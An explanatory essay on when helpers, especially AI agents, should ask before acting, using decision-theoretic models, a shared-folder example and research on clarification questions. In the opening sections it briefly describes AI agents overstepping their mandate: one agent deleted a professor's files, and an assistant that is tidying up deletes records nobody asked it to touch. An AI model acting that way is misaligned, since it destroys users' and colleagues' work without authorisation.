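# Helper effort and coordination costs as reasons for asking before acting

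## The argument that cheap labour makes asking unnecessary

People who want to help someone often ask before they start. A neighbour asks before pruning the branch that hangs over the fence, and a new assistant asks before rearranging the filing cabinet. Some groups make this a written rule. The *Contribution Guide* for Go, an open-source programming language, tells contributors to "discuss any significant change before starting the work". An ask-first norm is a rule or custom like this one, under which a helper should get an answer from the person concerned before acting.

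One explanation of ask-first norms is economic. Asking a question usually takes much less effort than doing the work, and it keeps the helper from spending a day on something nobody wants. When several people help at once, asking also keeps them from duplicating or undoing each other's work.

Saving the helper effort may be a weaker reason for asking first when the helper is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, such as editing files, sending emails or placing orders on someone's behalf. If an agent can do half a day of human work in minutes, at almost no cost, then a wasted attempt hardly matters and perhaps the agent can skip the question. That depends on what the question was for.

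### Two kinds of question

A helper is a person or AI agent that does work for someone else. The recipient is the person whose affairs the help affects, usually called the "user" when the helper is an AI agent.

A helper may ask for clarification about what the recipient wants or for permission to take an action already specified. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates these requests in 156 short scenarios, in each of which a language model must act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. For example, an agent lacks a fact if it has to ask which of two identically named files the user means. Even an agent that knows everything about a file can lack permission to delete it permanently.

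Different kinds of question also need different answers. In a follow-up experiment, Pochampally gave a plain go-ahead to every agent that stopped with a question. This resolved 97.5% of the simple permission requests but was far less reliable with mixed questions, as one would expect, since approval alone doesn't tell an agent which option to choose. The kinds of question are not always easy to tell apart, though. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and they agreed more on whether the agent should go ahead at all than on which of the four responses was right (0.54 against 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

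An agent whose work takes little effort can avoid some questions by doing the task both ways. If it doesn't know which of two budget files to use, it can write the report twice and let the user pick. This doesn't work when the question is whether to delete a file, because the agent can't both delete the file and keep it.

### The shared folder

A user asks a helper for a report drawn from the documents in a shared folder. The helper notices 400 badly named, apparently outdated files cluttering the folder. The helper could rename or delete them, though the user hasn't asked for either. The job would take a human assistant half a day but an AI agent only minutes. Colleagues use the folder too, and the helper can't tell from the file names which files they still open.

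The folder's settings let the helper do all of this, but access is different from a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) uses interviews and a survey to study how software practitioners make permission decisions, and recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The practitioners also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

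A questionnaire in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives ordinary users a very similar case, in which an assistant that is tidying up decides to permanently delete an old record nobody asked it to touch. Participants choose between letting it do so automatically, having it ask first, and never allowing it. The last option suggests that a helper can do something other than act or ask. It can also deliver the report, mention the 400 files in a closing line and leave them alone.

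Not everyone wants a helper to ask first. Some of Pochampally's scenarios come in pairs that differ only in whether the user requested the action. For example, the same calendar edit follows either an instruction to move a meeting or an instruction to look for conflicts and describe them. Without the request, the ten language models' willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among the study's three students, votes for acting fell much less, from 80.6% to 52.8%, and most of them still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. Three students are a small sample, but the result gives some support to the case against asking.

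Whether a helper can skip asking depends largely on whether the action can be undone. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, or if restoring it would take far more work or money than the action itself. Renaming 400 files is reversible if the helper keeps a list of the old names. Moving them to a Trash folder that keeps files for 30 days is reversible during that time, and deleting them permanently without a backup is irreversible.

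A helper can also delete files by accident. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how an agent deleted files belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago after he asked it to update page numbers in old lecture notes. He later recovered the files from Dropbox. A norm of asking first would have done little for him, because it covers only what a helper intends to do.

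### The argument in four steps

The case for letting the agent tidy the folder unasked runs as follows.

1. Ask-first norms exist mainly to save helpers wasted effort and to prevent duplicated or conflicting action.
2. AI labour costs almost nothing.
3. A norm lapses when its reason does.
4. So AI agents need not ask first.

Open-source software, which volunteers and companies write in public, offers good evidence for step 1. React is a widely used library for building web interfaces, and its *How to Contribute* recommends that anyone planning a non-trivial change first file an issue, a public note describing the plan. The maintainers' stated aim is to reach agreement "before you put significant effort into it". Someone who is only fixing a bug may submit the fix right away. The case for asking is stronger when more work is at stake, as the economic explanation predicts.

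Saving effort doesn't fully explain even these rules. React's maintainers also want an issue before any change to the public API, the set of commands that other people's programs rely on, and such a change can be tiny. The Go project lists preventing duplicated effort as one purpose of opening an issue, along with checking that the design is sound and that the idea fits the language's goals. An early design check saves the contributor work, but it also protects the language from a bad design, which matters however little the contributor's time is worth.

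The programmer Simon Willison's *Writing code is cheap now* expresses the attitude behind step 2, though it doesn't give prices. He argues that many engineering habits developed because coding time was expensive, and that programmers should now question them. When they feel that something isn't worth building, he suggests starting an agent on it anyway, since at worst they find ten minutes later that the result wasn't worth the computing cost. This worst case assumes that the discarded attempt doesn't affect anyone else's work. He also warns that code still costs much more to produce when it has to be good, meaning that someone has checked it and it solves the right problem.

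The principle behind step 3 has a long history in law. Section 3510 of the California Civil Code, which the law firm Adams Stirling reproduces in its *Maxims of Jurisprudence*, reads, "When the reason of a rule ceases, so should the rule itself." In *Flores-Haro v. Slade* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Oregon illustrated the Latin version of the maxim with a reduced speed limit near a school, which would lose its purpose if the school were gone.

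Developers already act on something like step 4. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* contains a sample instruction that forbids the agent to ask a human to confirm its assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". The guide also reproduces an instruction from Cursor, an AI code editor, that the agent should almost never ask whether to proceed with a plan. It should carry out the plan and then ask whether the user accepts the changes. The unstated premise is that labour is cheap, since few people would pay a human programmer to build a whole feature just to find out whether the client likes the idea.

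The stated premise, however, is that the user can reject the edits. OpenAI also advises that an agent should be much quicker to ask before deleting files than before searching them, although deleting takes it no more effort. Its later guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, combines a general bias towards action with an instruction to stop before irreversible or destructive steps and when the scope of the task changes significantly. So the practice supports a narrower conclusion than step 4, namely that an agent need not ask first when the work takes little effort and the user can easily discard it.

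### What step 1 runs together

Step 1 joins two reasons with an "and", and cheaper labour needn't affect them equally.

The first reason to ask is to avoid wasting helper effort (*e*), the labour that the helper spends on the action, whoever pays for it. If the user sees the tidied folder and wants the old one back, a human assistant has wasted four hours, and an AI agent a few minutes. This loss falls roughly in proportion to the price of the work.

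The other reason is coordination cost, which is what it takes to fit one party's actions to another's, or what is lost when they do not fit. Part of this cost is duplicated work, where two helpers do the same task. If two agents each sort the 400 files into a proposed list, the extra list takes only minutes to produce, so this part of the cost falls as labour gets cheaper.

Faster work by the helper does not reduce the time lost to conflicting changes, which each work alone but fail or undo each other when combined. Suppose a colleague builds a spreadsheet that draws its figures from one of the badly named files on the same morning that the helper renames it. The link breaks, and the spreadsheet produces an error. If 20 of the 400 files are in use like this and a colleague loses fifteen minutes to each broken link, the colleagues lose five hours in total, whether the renaming took half a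 day or three minutes.

Cheaper labour might reduce this loss if an agent can find and repair the links as easily as it broke them. It might also increase the loss, because a helper that can rename 400 files in minutes will have many more occasions to do so. Step 2 isn't enough to determine which will happen.

The effort a task required also used to protect the colleagues by accident. A human assistant facing half a day of dull work has a selfish reason to check that somebody wants it, and the question gives the user a chance to mention the spreadsheet. An agent has almost no such reason to ask, even though the spreadsheet is just as fragile.

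### Whether the norm has other reasons

The word "mainly" in step 1 is too weak to support step 3. A norm lapses only when every reason strong enough to support it has gone. If the road past the closed school also runs past a hospital, the speed limit is still sensible. The argument therefore fails if something besides effort and coordination is reason enough for ask-first norms.

Legal scholarship applies a similar standard. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 works on outdated laws. He counts a rule as obsolete when changed circumstances have falsified its assumptions and so made it less likely to have predominantly desirable effects. The expiry of a rule's purpose is one of four ways this can happen. On his account, judging a rule obsolete requires a value judgement as well as facts, so a fall in the price of labour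 would not be enough by itself. The California code also has a companion maxim for the opposite case, in section 3511, under which the rule should be the same where the reason is the same.

There are at least three other reasons to ask before helping. One is the recipient's authority over their own affairs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of a doctor who is legally obliged to seek a patient's consent even when she is confident that she knows best. Another is that recipients know their own wishes and abilities better than the helper does. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development appeals to this reason in *Disability etiquette* when it advises people to ask before they help. The third is saving face, since unrequested help can imply that the recipient isn't competent. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) draws this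 risk from psychological research on helping.

### Who bears which cost

The harm of unwanted action (*H*) is the harm an unwanted or mistaken action does to others, not counting the helper's effort. It includes conflicting changes and is worse when the action can't be undone. The cost of asking (*k*) is the interruption, answering time and delay that one question causes. Whether a helper should ask depends on how *H* and *k* compare with *e*, and on how likely the recipient is to want the action.

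Some coordination costs also fall on the user. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), which is about robots that help without waiting for a command, lists several of these, including answering questions, giving instructions, demonstrating a task, and supervising a robot the user does not yet trust. A robot can also get in the user's way when they work in the same space.

| Cost | In the shared folder | Who bears it with a human helper | Who bears it with an AI agent |
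|---|---|---|---|
| Helper effort (*e*) | Sorting 400 files | The assistant, or the employer who pays for the half day | Whoever pays for a few minutes of computing |
| Duplicated work | A second helper sorts the same files | The second helper, or the employer | Whoever pays for the second run |
| Harm of unwanted action (*H*): conflicting changes | A new file name breaks a spreadsheet | Colleagues | Colleagues |
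| Harm of unwanted action (*H*): lost files | A deleted file turns out to matter | The user and colleagues | The user and colleagues |
| Cost of asking (*k*) | "May I delete these files?" | The user, who answers; the assistant, who waits | The user, who answers and waits for the result |
| Supervision and review | Checking 400 new names | The user | The user |

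## A rule for when asking beats acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) described a general method for deciding whether a program should do nothing, ask, or go ahead. He illustrated it with LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program that analysed each message its user opened and tried to help with scheduling. If an email mentioned lunch on Friday, the user might want a calendar entry or might only want to read the message.

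### Horvitz's model

The method starts with the probability that the user has goal *G* given evidence *E*, which Horvitz writes as *p*(*G*|*E*). LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want the calendar, using a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

He then assigns a utility, a number from 0 to 1, to each of four outcomes:

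- *u*(*A*,*G*): LookOut opens the calendar, and the user wanted it.
- *u*(*A*,¬*G*): LookOut opens the calendar, and the user didn't want it.
- *u*(¬*A*,*G*): LookOut does nothing, and the user wanted the calendar.
- *u*(¬*A*,¬*G*): LookOut does nothing, and the user didn't want the calendar.

The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Writing *p* for *p*(*G*|*E*):

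Acting: *p* × *u*(*A*,*G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*A*,¬*G*)

Not acting: *p* × *u*(¬*A*,*G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(¬*A*,¬*G*)

Plotted against *p*, both expressions are straight lines. They cross at a threshold probability, *p*\*, and the program should act only when *p* is above it. Setting the two expressions equal gives *p*\* = *x* / (*x* + *y*), where *x* is what the user loses when the program acts but help is unwanted, and *y* is what the user loses when it fails to give wanted help.

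Suppose the four utilities, in the order listed, are 1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Then *x* and *y* are both 0.5, and LookOut should open the calendar if it is more than 50% sure the user wants it. An unwanted window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else. If that lowers its utility from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold rises to about 62%. The threshold falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing out on wanted help is then worse.

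Asking adds a third line to the graph. An unnecessary question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is usually worse than acting immediately. Asking is therefore most useful at intermediate probabilities. If the utility of asking is 0.9 when the user wants the calendar and 0.75 when the user doesn't, then with the original numbers LookOut should do nothing below about 27%, ask between 27% and 78%, and act above 78%. If questions were annoying enough, the middle range would disappear and LookOut should never ask. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

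### Whose costs the model counts

All these utilities measure value to the user. Horvitz's test is whether acting has greater expected value than inaction "for the user", with no separate term for the helper's effort. Leaving it out hardly matters for a program that opens a calendar window.

Later work on AI agents mostly weighs the same benefits and drawbacks. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, subtracts four drawbacks from the benefits of an action: interruption, questioning, mistaken execution and loss of privacy. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent asks only when the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the user's time and effort. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) counts the burden on the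 user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help.

In effect, these researchers already give the agent's effort no weight, and their agents still ask questions. In a household planning test with simulated users, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for an agent trained to ask clarification questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that always asked. So a good agent asks selectively even when nobody counts its effort.

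An older paper, *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009), is the nearest precedent for counting effort. Its rule for whether help is worthwhile includes the helper's own costs. In its example, Alice and Bob are cooking dinner together, and Bob knows there are no tomatoes left for the sauce Alice may be making. He should go to the market only if the likely benefit to the dinner exceeds the cost of the trip. Kamar and colleagues give separate rules for helping, informing and asking. They compare each action with not taking it, but they don't compare asking about a piece of help with simply providing it.

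### Adding the helper's effort

This reference extends Horvitz's model as follows to make that comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the recipient wants the action, and *B* the benefit if they do. As before, *H* is the harm if they don't, *e* is the helper's effort and *k* is the cost of asking. Doing nothing has a value of zero.

A helper who acts without asking spends *e* either way, gains *B* with probability *p* and causes *H* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected value of acting is

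*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *e*.

A helper who asks pays *k* either way. If the answer is yes, the helper does the work and the result is worth *B* − *e*. If the answer is no, the helper does nothing more. The expected value of asking is

*p*(*B* − *e*) − *k*.

Subtracting the value of acting from the value of asking leaves (1 − *p*)(*H* + *e*) − *k*. Asking therefore beats acting when

(1 − *p*)(*H* + *e*) > *k*.

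The benefit *B* cancels out because a helper who asks still does the job whenever the recipient wants it. Asking makes a difference only when the recipient doesn't want the job, and then it prevents both the harm and the wasted effort.

Asking also has to beat doing nothing, which it does when

*p*(*B* − *e*) > *k*.

If the job is barely worth the effort even when wanted, or the recipient is very unlikely to want it, the helper shouldn't bother them with a question.

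These two conditions match Horvitz's two thresholds. They also fit a standard idea in decision theory, the expected value of perfect information, which is the gain a decision-maker can expect from removing all uncertainty before choosing. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) equates it with expected regret. Here it is the smaller of (1 − *p*)(*H* + *e*) and *p*(*B* − *e*), since without asking, the helper could still choose the better of acting and doing nothing. The question is worth asking if this value exceeds *k*.

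### The shared folder in minutes

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose there is a 90% chance (*p* = 0.9) that the user wants the folder of 400 files tidied. A tidy folder would save 300 minutes of searching, and a question takes five minutes of reading, answering and waiting. A human assistant needs 240 minutes to rename the files, while an agent's effort is close to zero. Unwanted renaming would take 30 minutes to put right, for instance because it breaks two spreadsheet links that each take fifteen minutes to repair. After an unwanted deletion without a backup, recreating the lost documents would take 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours.

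| Action | *e* | *H* | (1 − *p*)(*H* + *e*) | *k* | Better choice | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human renames the files | 240 | 30 | 27 | 5 | Ask | 0.981 |
| Agent renames the files | near 0 | 30 | 3 | 5 | Act | 0.833 |
| Agent deletes the files without a backup | near 0 | 3,000 | 300 | 5 | Ask | 0.998 |

Asking also beats doing nothing in all three cases, because *p*(*B* − *e*) is 54 minutes for the human and 270 for the agent, both well above five.

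The agent gains little by renaming without asking. Acting is worth 267 minutes and asking is worth 265, so a slightly more harmful mistake or a slightly quicker question would make asking better. For deletion, asking is still worth 265 minutes but acting is worth −30, so acting is worse than leaving the folder alone, even though the user probably wants the files gone.

The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which asking and acting are equally good, 1 − *k*/(*H* + *e*). A human should ask before renaming the files unless more than 98.1% sure that the user wants it, while an agent needs to be only 83.3% sure. To delete the files without asking, the agent would have to be more than 99.8% sure.

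A single confidence cut-off therefore works badly across different actions, as Tang and colleagues also warn. With a 95% cut-off, an agent that was 90% sure would ask an unnecessary question about renaming, and one that was 96% sure would permanently delete the files without asking.

### What free labour removes

When labour is free, *e* is zero, so *H* + *e* reduces to *H* and the condition for asking becomes (1 − *p*)*H* > *k*.

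That changes the answer for renaming, because 24 of the 27 minutes that a human's question is expected to save are wasted effort and only three are harm to others. The economic explanation of the ask-first norm is largely right about this case, and so is the conclusion that an agent can skip the question. Effort is a minor reason to ask before deletion. Even if deleting the files took a human 240 minutes, the value of the question would rise only from 300 minutes to 324.

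An agent's low effort therefore justifies acting without asking only if *H* is also small. With a 10% chance that the action is unwanted and a question that takes five minutes, *H* must be below 50 minutes. If the renaming broke 20 links instead of two, *H* would be 300 minutes and asking would save 30 minutes on average, so the agent should ask even if its own work took no effort.

Lower helper effort can also create reasons to ask, because more jobs become worth offering. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that the user wants the files renamed. A human assistant shouldn't bring it up, because the expected gain, *p*(*B* − *e*), is three minutes and asking takes five. For an agent the expected gain is 15 minutes, so the question is worthwhile.

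An agent that applied this rule to every possible job could ask its user too many questions. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a similar problem with an assistant that used Horvitz's framework to choose which suggestions to show. The paper attributes the excess suggestions to the framework's treatment of each action as independent, when the value of one more suggestion depends on how many others the user is already seeing. The developers capped suggestions at one a minute. In the rule above, *k* should rise with each further question asked within a short time.

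### Which assumptions are doubtful

The rule assumes that answers are truthful and complete, that all the costs can be measured in one unit, and that the helper knows *p*, though any of these assumptions may fail.

A user may never answer a question. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, worked with software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group. An assistant couldn't predict when its user would reply, or tell whether the user had seen the question, and the wait could hold up everyone else at the meeting. Scerri and colleagues therefore had assistants plan for getting no reply, for example by delaying the meeting to allow more time for a decision. For a shared task like this, *k* has to include other people's waiting as well as the user's.

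Wrong answers make asking less valuable. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated robots that had failed at a task and could either act on their own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A question carried the same penalty as three retries, and a wrong repair carried the same penalty as ten. If answers were perfect, a robot should ask whenever it is less than 70% sure of its diagnosis. Pathak and Krishna instead assumed that people answer correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%, which lowers the threshold to about 59%. An answer can also be truthful but incomplete, as when a user agrees to the renaming without mentioning the 20 files that colleagues still use.

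Measuring everything in minutes is reasonable when only time is at stake, but doubtful when the stakes include something like an irreplaceable photograph, which is hard to value in minutes. Adding up the minutes also lets a gain to the user cancel a loss to colleagues, who may not accept the exchange. Kamar et al. avoid this problem by assuming that everyone in the group has agreed on what to maximise.

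Tang and colleagues assign weights to most costs but leave authorisation out of the sum. They hold that no benefit can justify an action the user hasn't authorised, although the agent may still ask for authorisation. If they are right, the rule applies only to actions the helper already has permission to take, and a low value of *H* can't substitute for that permission.

The assumption that the helper knows *p* is probably the weakest. Pathak and Krishna tested six fairly small open models and found that their stated confidence didn't predict whether their diagnoses were right. A fourfold change in the cost of a question also didn't affect how often they asked. The models were judging why a robot had failed rather than what a user wanted, and larger models may do better. Dong and colleagues got more encouraging results from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which estimated the probabilities of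 different user wishes before deciding whether to ask. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence cut-offs in 18 of 20 conditions, so rough estimates can be useful.

The damage from a bad estimate depends on *H*. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that the user wants the files gone, when the true figure is 90%. It would calculate that a question saves only three minutes and delete the files without asking, which loses an average of 295 minutes compared with asking. The same overconfidence about renaming would make no difference, since acting is the better choice even at 90%.

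The rule also leaves out some choices. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) lists several for a proactive assistant, including making a suggestion, continuing to observe and choosing a reversible alternative. When LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it showed the user the most relevant week or month instead of guessing a day. Moving the 400 files to the Trash folder instead of deleting them might reduce *H* from 3,000 minutes to 30, and then the agent wouldn't need to ask. In a question-answering test where users could correct the agent afterwards with little effort, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often gained nothing over answering and waiting for a correction.

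## Whether people ask in order to save effort

According to step 1 of the argument, ask-first norms come mainly from effort and coordination. The decision rule can't be used to test this claim, because it only specifies when asking is the better choice for a helper, not why people ask. If effort is the main reason, people should rarely ask before a job that takes a second and usually ask before a long job that the recipient might not want.

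### A long menu and a short one

*Act or Clarify?*, by Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues, reports two experiments on when people ask clarification questions. In the first, 125 native English speakers in the US and UK read short scenarios. In one scenario, a customer walks into a bar and asks, "What drinks do you have?" The customer wants either a cocktail or a soft drink, and the bartender may not know which. Participants chose one of four replies: naming every drink, naming only the cocktails, naming only the soft drinks, or asking what the customer wanted.

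The scenarios differed in two ways. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind, so a complete answer named four or eight drinks. The background story indicated that customers were equally likely to want either kind, or almost certain to want one in particular. Each participant answered one scenario for each of the four combinations.

When the menu was long, people asked for clarification much more often if they didn't know what the customer wanted. The odds of asking were about five times as high as when the customer's wishes were fairly clear (log-odds coefficient 1.58, 95% credible interval 0.75 to 2.48). A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, if the statistical model is right. When the menu was short, uncertainty had no reliable effect on asking (−0.21, interval −0.99 to 0.58). Participants instead dealt with uncertainty by listing every item, and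 the odds of a complete list were about seven times as high as when the customer's wishes were fairly clear (2.00, interval 0.87 to 3.74).

Averaged over both levels of uncertainty, the longer menu roughly doubled the odds of a question. The coefficient was 0.40 (interval 0.13 to 0.67), which is half the difference between the two menus under the study's coding. The effort explanation predicts this result, because listing eight drinks takes more effort than listing four, so a bartender with the longer menu saves more effort by asking.

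### The expected-regret model

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best action the person could have chosen with full information. In the bar, a short answer is worth 1 if it names the right kind of drink and 0 if it names the wrong kind. A complete answer is worth 1 − δ whatever the customer wants, where δ is the penalty for its length. The customer wants the less likely kind of drink with probability ε.

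A bartender who names everything always loses δ compared with the ideal short answer. A bartender who guesses the likelier kind loses 1 with probability ε. The better of these two options therefore has an expected regret, *R*, equal to the smaller of δ and ε. The probability of asking rises with *R* along an S-shaped curve:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(*R* − *c*)))

Here *c* is the expected regret at which a person is as likely to ask as not, and τ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Fitting the model to the answers gave average values of 3.60 for τ and 0.18 for *c*. The estimated cost of a complete answer was 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. The estimate of ε was 0.49 under high uncertainty and 0.17 under low uncertainty.

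Putting these averages into the formula gives the following probabilities. The last row is a hypothetical case in which a complete answer costs nothing.

| Menu | Customer's wishes | δ | ε | Expected regret | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Uncertain | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Long | Fairly clear | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Short | Uncertain | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
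| Short | Fairly clear | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Costless to recite | Uncertain | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.34 |

The two short-menu rows are identical because naming all four drinks is the best reply whether or not the bartender knows what the customer wants. With the long menu, knowing the customer's likely taste makes guessing worthwhile, which lowers the expected regret and so weakens the reason to ask.

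When a complete answer takes no effort, the bartender in the model has no reason to ask. The probability of asking in the last row is still 0.34 because the model uses a soft threshold, a curve that allows for some randomness in people's choices and never quite reaches zero. This value is also poorly known. If *c* moves across its credible interval, from 0.06 to 0.30, while τ stays at 3.60, the probability falls from about 0.45 to 0.25. No participant faced an answer that took no effort, and someone who picked among the four replies at random would have asked 25% of the time. The 0.34 therefore doesn't show that more than half of the questions (0.34 out of 0.62) would remain if effort didn't matter, a result that would seriously weaken step 1.

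Within the range the experiment covered, the model predicted people's choices better than versions that left out either the effort of giving the complete answer or the uncertainty, and its predictions were consistent with how often people asked. It was less accurate about which drinks they named when they didn't ask, partly because participants tended to favour whichever kind the story had mentioned last.

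### Whose effort the menu measures

A long answer takes effort from the bartender, but the customer also has to listen to a list of eight drinks. The cost δ covers both, so a participant who asked may have wanted to save the customer's time rather than the bartender's. The study therefore doesn't isolate the helper's effort. Participants also clicked on a reply instead of reciting a menu, so any effort they saved was imaginary.

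The second experiment was about actions rather than answers. Of the 120 people recruited, two were excluded for failing attention checks. The other 118 read instructions from someone they were supposed to be helping and rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how likely they were to respond in various ways. In one scenario a friend in a small kitchen says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", and the kitchen has one, two or three closed cabinets. Other scenarios left it unclear how to do something or by when. Mistakes were minor in some scenarios, like opening the wrong cabinet, and serious in others, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

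When mistakes had worse consequences, the rating for asking rose by an estimated 4.5 points (interval 0.4 to 8.5) and the rating for acting straight away fell by 6.6 points (3.5 to 9.7), both small effects. Any doubt about what the speaker meant had a much larger effect, raising the rating for asking by 19.9 points (14.8 to 24.9). Further doubt, such as from a third cabinet, added almost nothing. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as a sign that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and only then choose among the actions.

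This experiment mostly varied the harm of a mistake, *H*. The helper's effort, *e*, varied only by accident, since swinging a sledgehammer is harder work than opening a cabinet. The result that effort explains least well comes from the scenarios where mistakes did little harm. Opening a cabinet takes about as long as asking which one holds the pots, yet doubt raised the rating for asking by 18.6 points there too (13.3 to 24.0). Perhaps people don't compare efforts when the difference is this small. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and someone standing in the kitchen might just open both doors.

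A brief search found no other experiment that varies how much work a helper faces and measures how often people ask. A clean test would vary only the amount of work. Some participants might tidy a colleague's folder by hand and others with a one-click tool. The result, the risk of a mistake and the question for the colleague to read would be the same in both groups. If questions almost disappeared among those with the tool, that would strongly support step 1.

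Both experiments also concern clarification questions. They leave permission requests out, because in every scenario somebody has already asked for the help.

### When the work takes a second

Everyday cases can separate effort from the other reasons, though less rigorously than an experiment would. Rader (2009), in *Yours, mine and (not) ours*, used interviews and system logs to study how groups manage shared files. People mostly kept to the files they thought of as their own. They were reluctant to delete anything that others might find useful, even though they disliked the clutter that built up. Effort can't explain this reluctance, because deleting a colleague's file from a shared drive takes one keystroke. However, this is evidence of restraint rather than of asking, since people can leave a file alone without asking anyone.

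Supplying a word in conversation is an even smaller job. When a person who stutters is stuck on a word, a listener can often guess it and say it in under a second, which is less work than asking whether to say it. A listener who cared only about saving effort would never ask. But the guess may be wrong, and even a correct guess stops the speaker from saying the word themselves. These are good reasons to wait, or to ask the speaker once, at a calm moment, what they prefer.

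Taking hold of a stranger's wheelchair is the best documented case, because disability organisations publish advice about it, often with reasons. Most of the reasons concern the person in the chair. One wheelchair user, writing for The Mighty (2018), a website of personal accounts of disability and illness, says that touching someone without asking is rude and awkward and could cause injury. Broward College warns that some people depend on their arms for balance, so a helper who grabs an arm could knock them over. The helper may also be wrong about what the person needs. United Spinal's *Disability Etiquette Guide* advises people to ask before helping and then follow instructions, because disabled people know their own capabilities.

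Some of the reasons for asking first would apply even to a push that was safe and useful. The World Institute on Disability (2022) counts a wheelchair, cane or communication board as an extension of its user's body. United Spinal groups touching a wheelchair with touching a person, which nobody wants without consent. Broward College appeals to independence. Penn State PRO Wellness' *Etiquette* advises respecting people's choices even when they seem to be struggling, and warns against moving a cane or wheelchair that its owner has set aside. Although moving an empty wheelchair two metres doesn't involve touching anybody, it can leave the owner unable to reach it.

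Disabled World's *Wheelchair Etiquette* gives the reason closest to a benefit for the helper, pointing out that asking first saves both people an awkward moment. The helper avoids embarrassment, which is no smaller when pushing the wheelchair is easy.

This evidence is limited because advice shows how organisations justify the norm to the public, and people may follow it for other reasons, including fear of looking rude. Organisations that want to change strangers' behaviour would also naturally stress the effect on the disabled person. Even so, if the norm were mainly meant to save effort, it would be odd for the advice to focus on injury, consent and independence.

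Most of the advice fits the decision rule with *e* set to zero. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the person doesn't want a push, and asking takes five seconds. Asking is then better if an unwanted push is worse than losing 25 seconds, and a jolt or a fright easily is. The rule also explains why Penn State PRO Wellness makes an exception for danger, when it advises people to help as they would help anybody else. If a wheelchair is rolling towards traffic, the delay from asking may be disastrous.

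The rule is harder to reconcile with the idea that the wheelchair is part of the person's body. Under the rule, a helper who is certain the person will say yes has no reason to ask. But if the reason for asking is consent, that helper still needs the person's agreement, as does the doctor who is confident that she knows best. A friend who pushes the same wheelchair up the same ramp every morning needn't ask each time, because the person in it has already agreed.

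Some of these cases can fairly be described as failures of coordination. A helper who pushes while the wheelchair user brakes is working against the user, and so perhaps is someone who deletes a file that a colleague is about to open. But the jolt and the missing file, like the broken spreadsheet links, are just as bad for the recipient when labour gets cheaper. The more broadly a defender of step 1 defines "coordination", the less of step 1 depends on the price of labour, and no plausible definition covers the wish not to be touched.

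### When the work takes a weekend

Surprise gifts present the opposite problem. Someone may spend ten hours knitting a scarf without asking whether the recipient wants one. If people ask in order to save effort, it seems the knitter should ask first, because the scarf takes so long to make and the recipient may well dislike the colour.

One explanation is that asking spoils the surprise. The decision rule assumes that a job is worth the same whether or not the helper asked first. With a gift it isn't. If the surprise is worth an extra *S* to a recipient who wants the gift, the expected value of giving it unasked becomes

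*p*(*B* + *S*) − (1 − *p*)*H* − *e*,

while the value of asking is still *p*(*B* − *e*) − *k*. Asking is now better only when

(1 − *p*)(*H* + *e*) > *k* + *pS*.

Asking also spoils the surprise, which is a loss only for people who would have liked the present. Suppose the scarf takes 600 minutes to knit, there is a 90% chance that the recipient wants it, and an unwanted scarf does no harm beyond taking up space. Asking saves an average of 60 minutes of knitting. If asking takes five minutes, keeping the secret makes sense when surprising someone who wants the scarf is worth more than about 61 minutes.

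Effort still matters here, and the person making the gift would ask the recipient first if the surprise were worth less. People who make presents often seem to protect their effort in other ways, such as asking the recipient's sister about colours or waiting for a hint. The gift therefore shows only that having a lot of effort at risk isn't enough to make people ask. Even if the recipient would have chosen something different, the effort may not be entirely wasted, since part of what they value may be that somebody spent ten hours on them.

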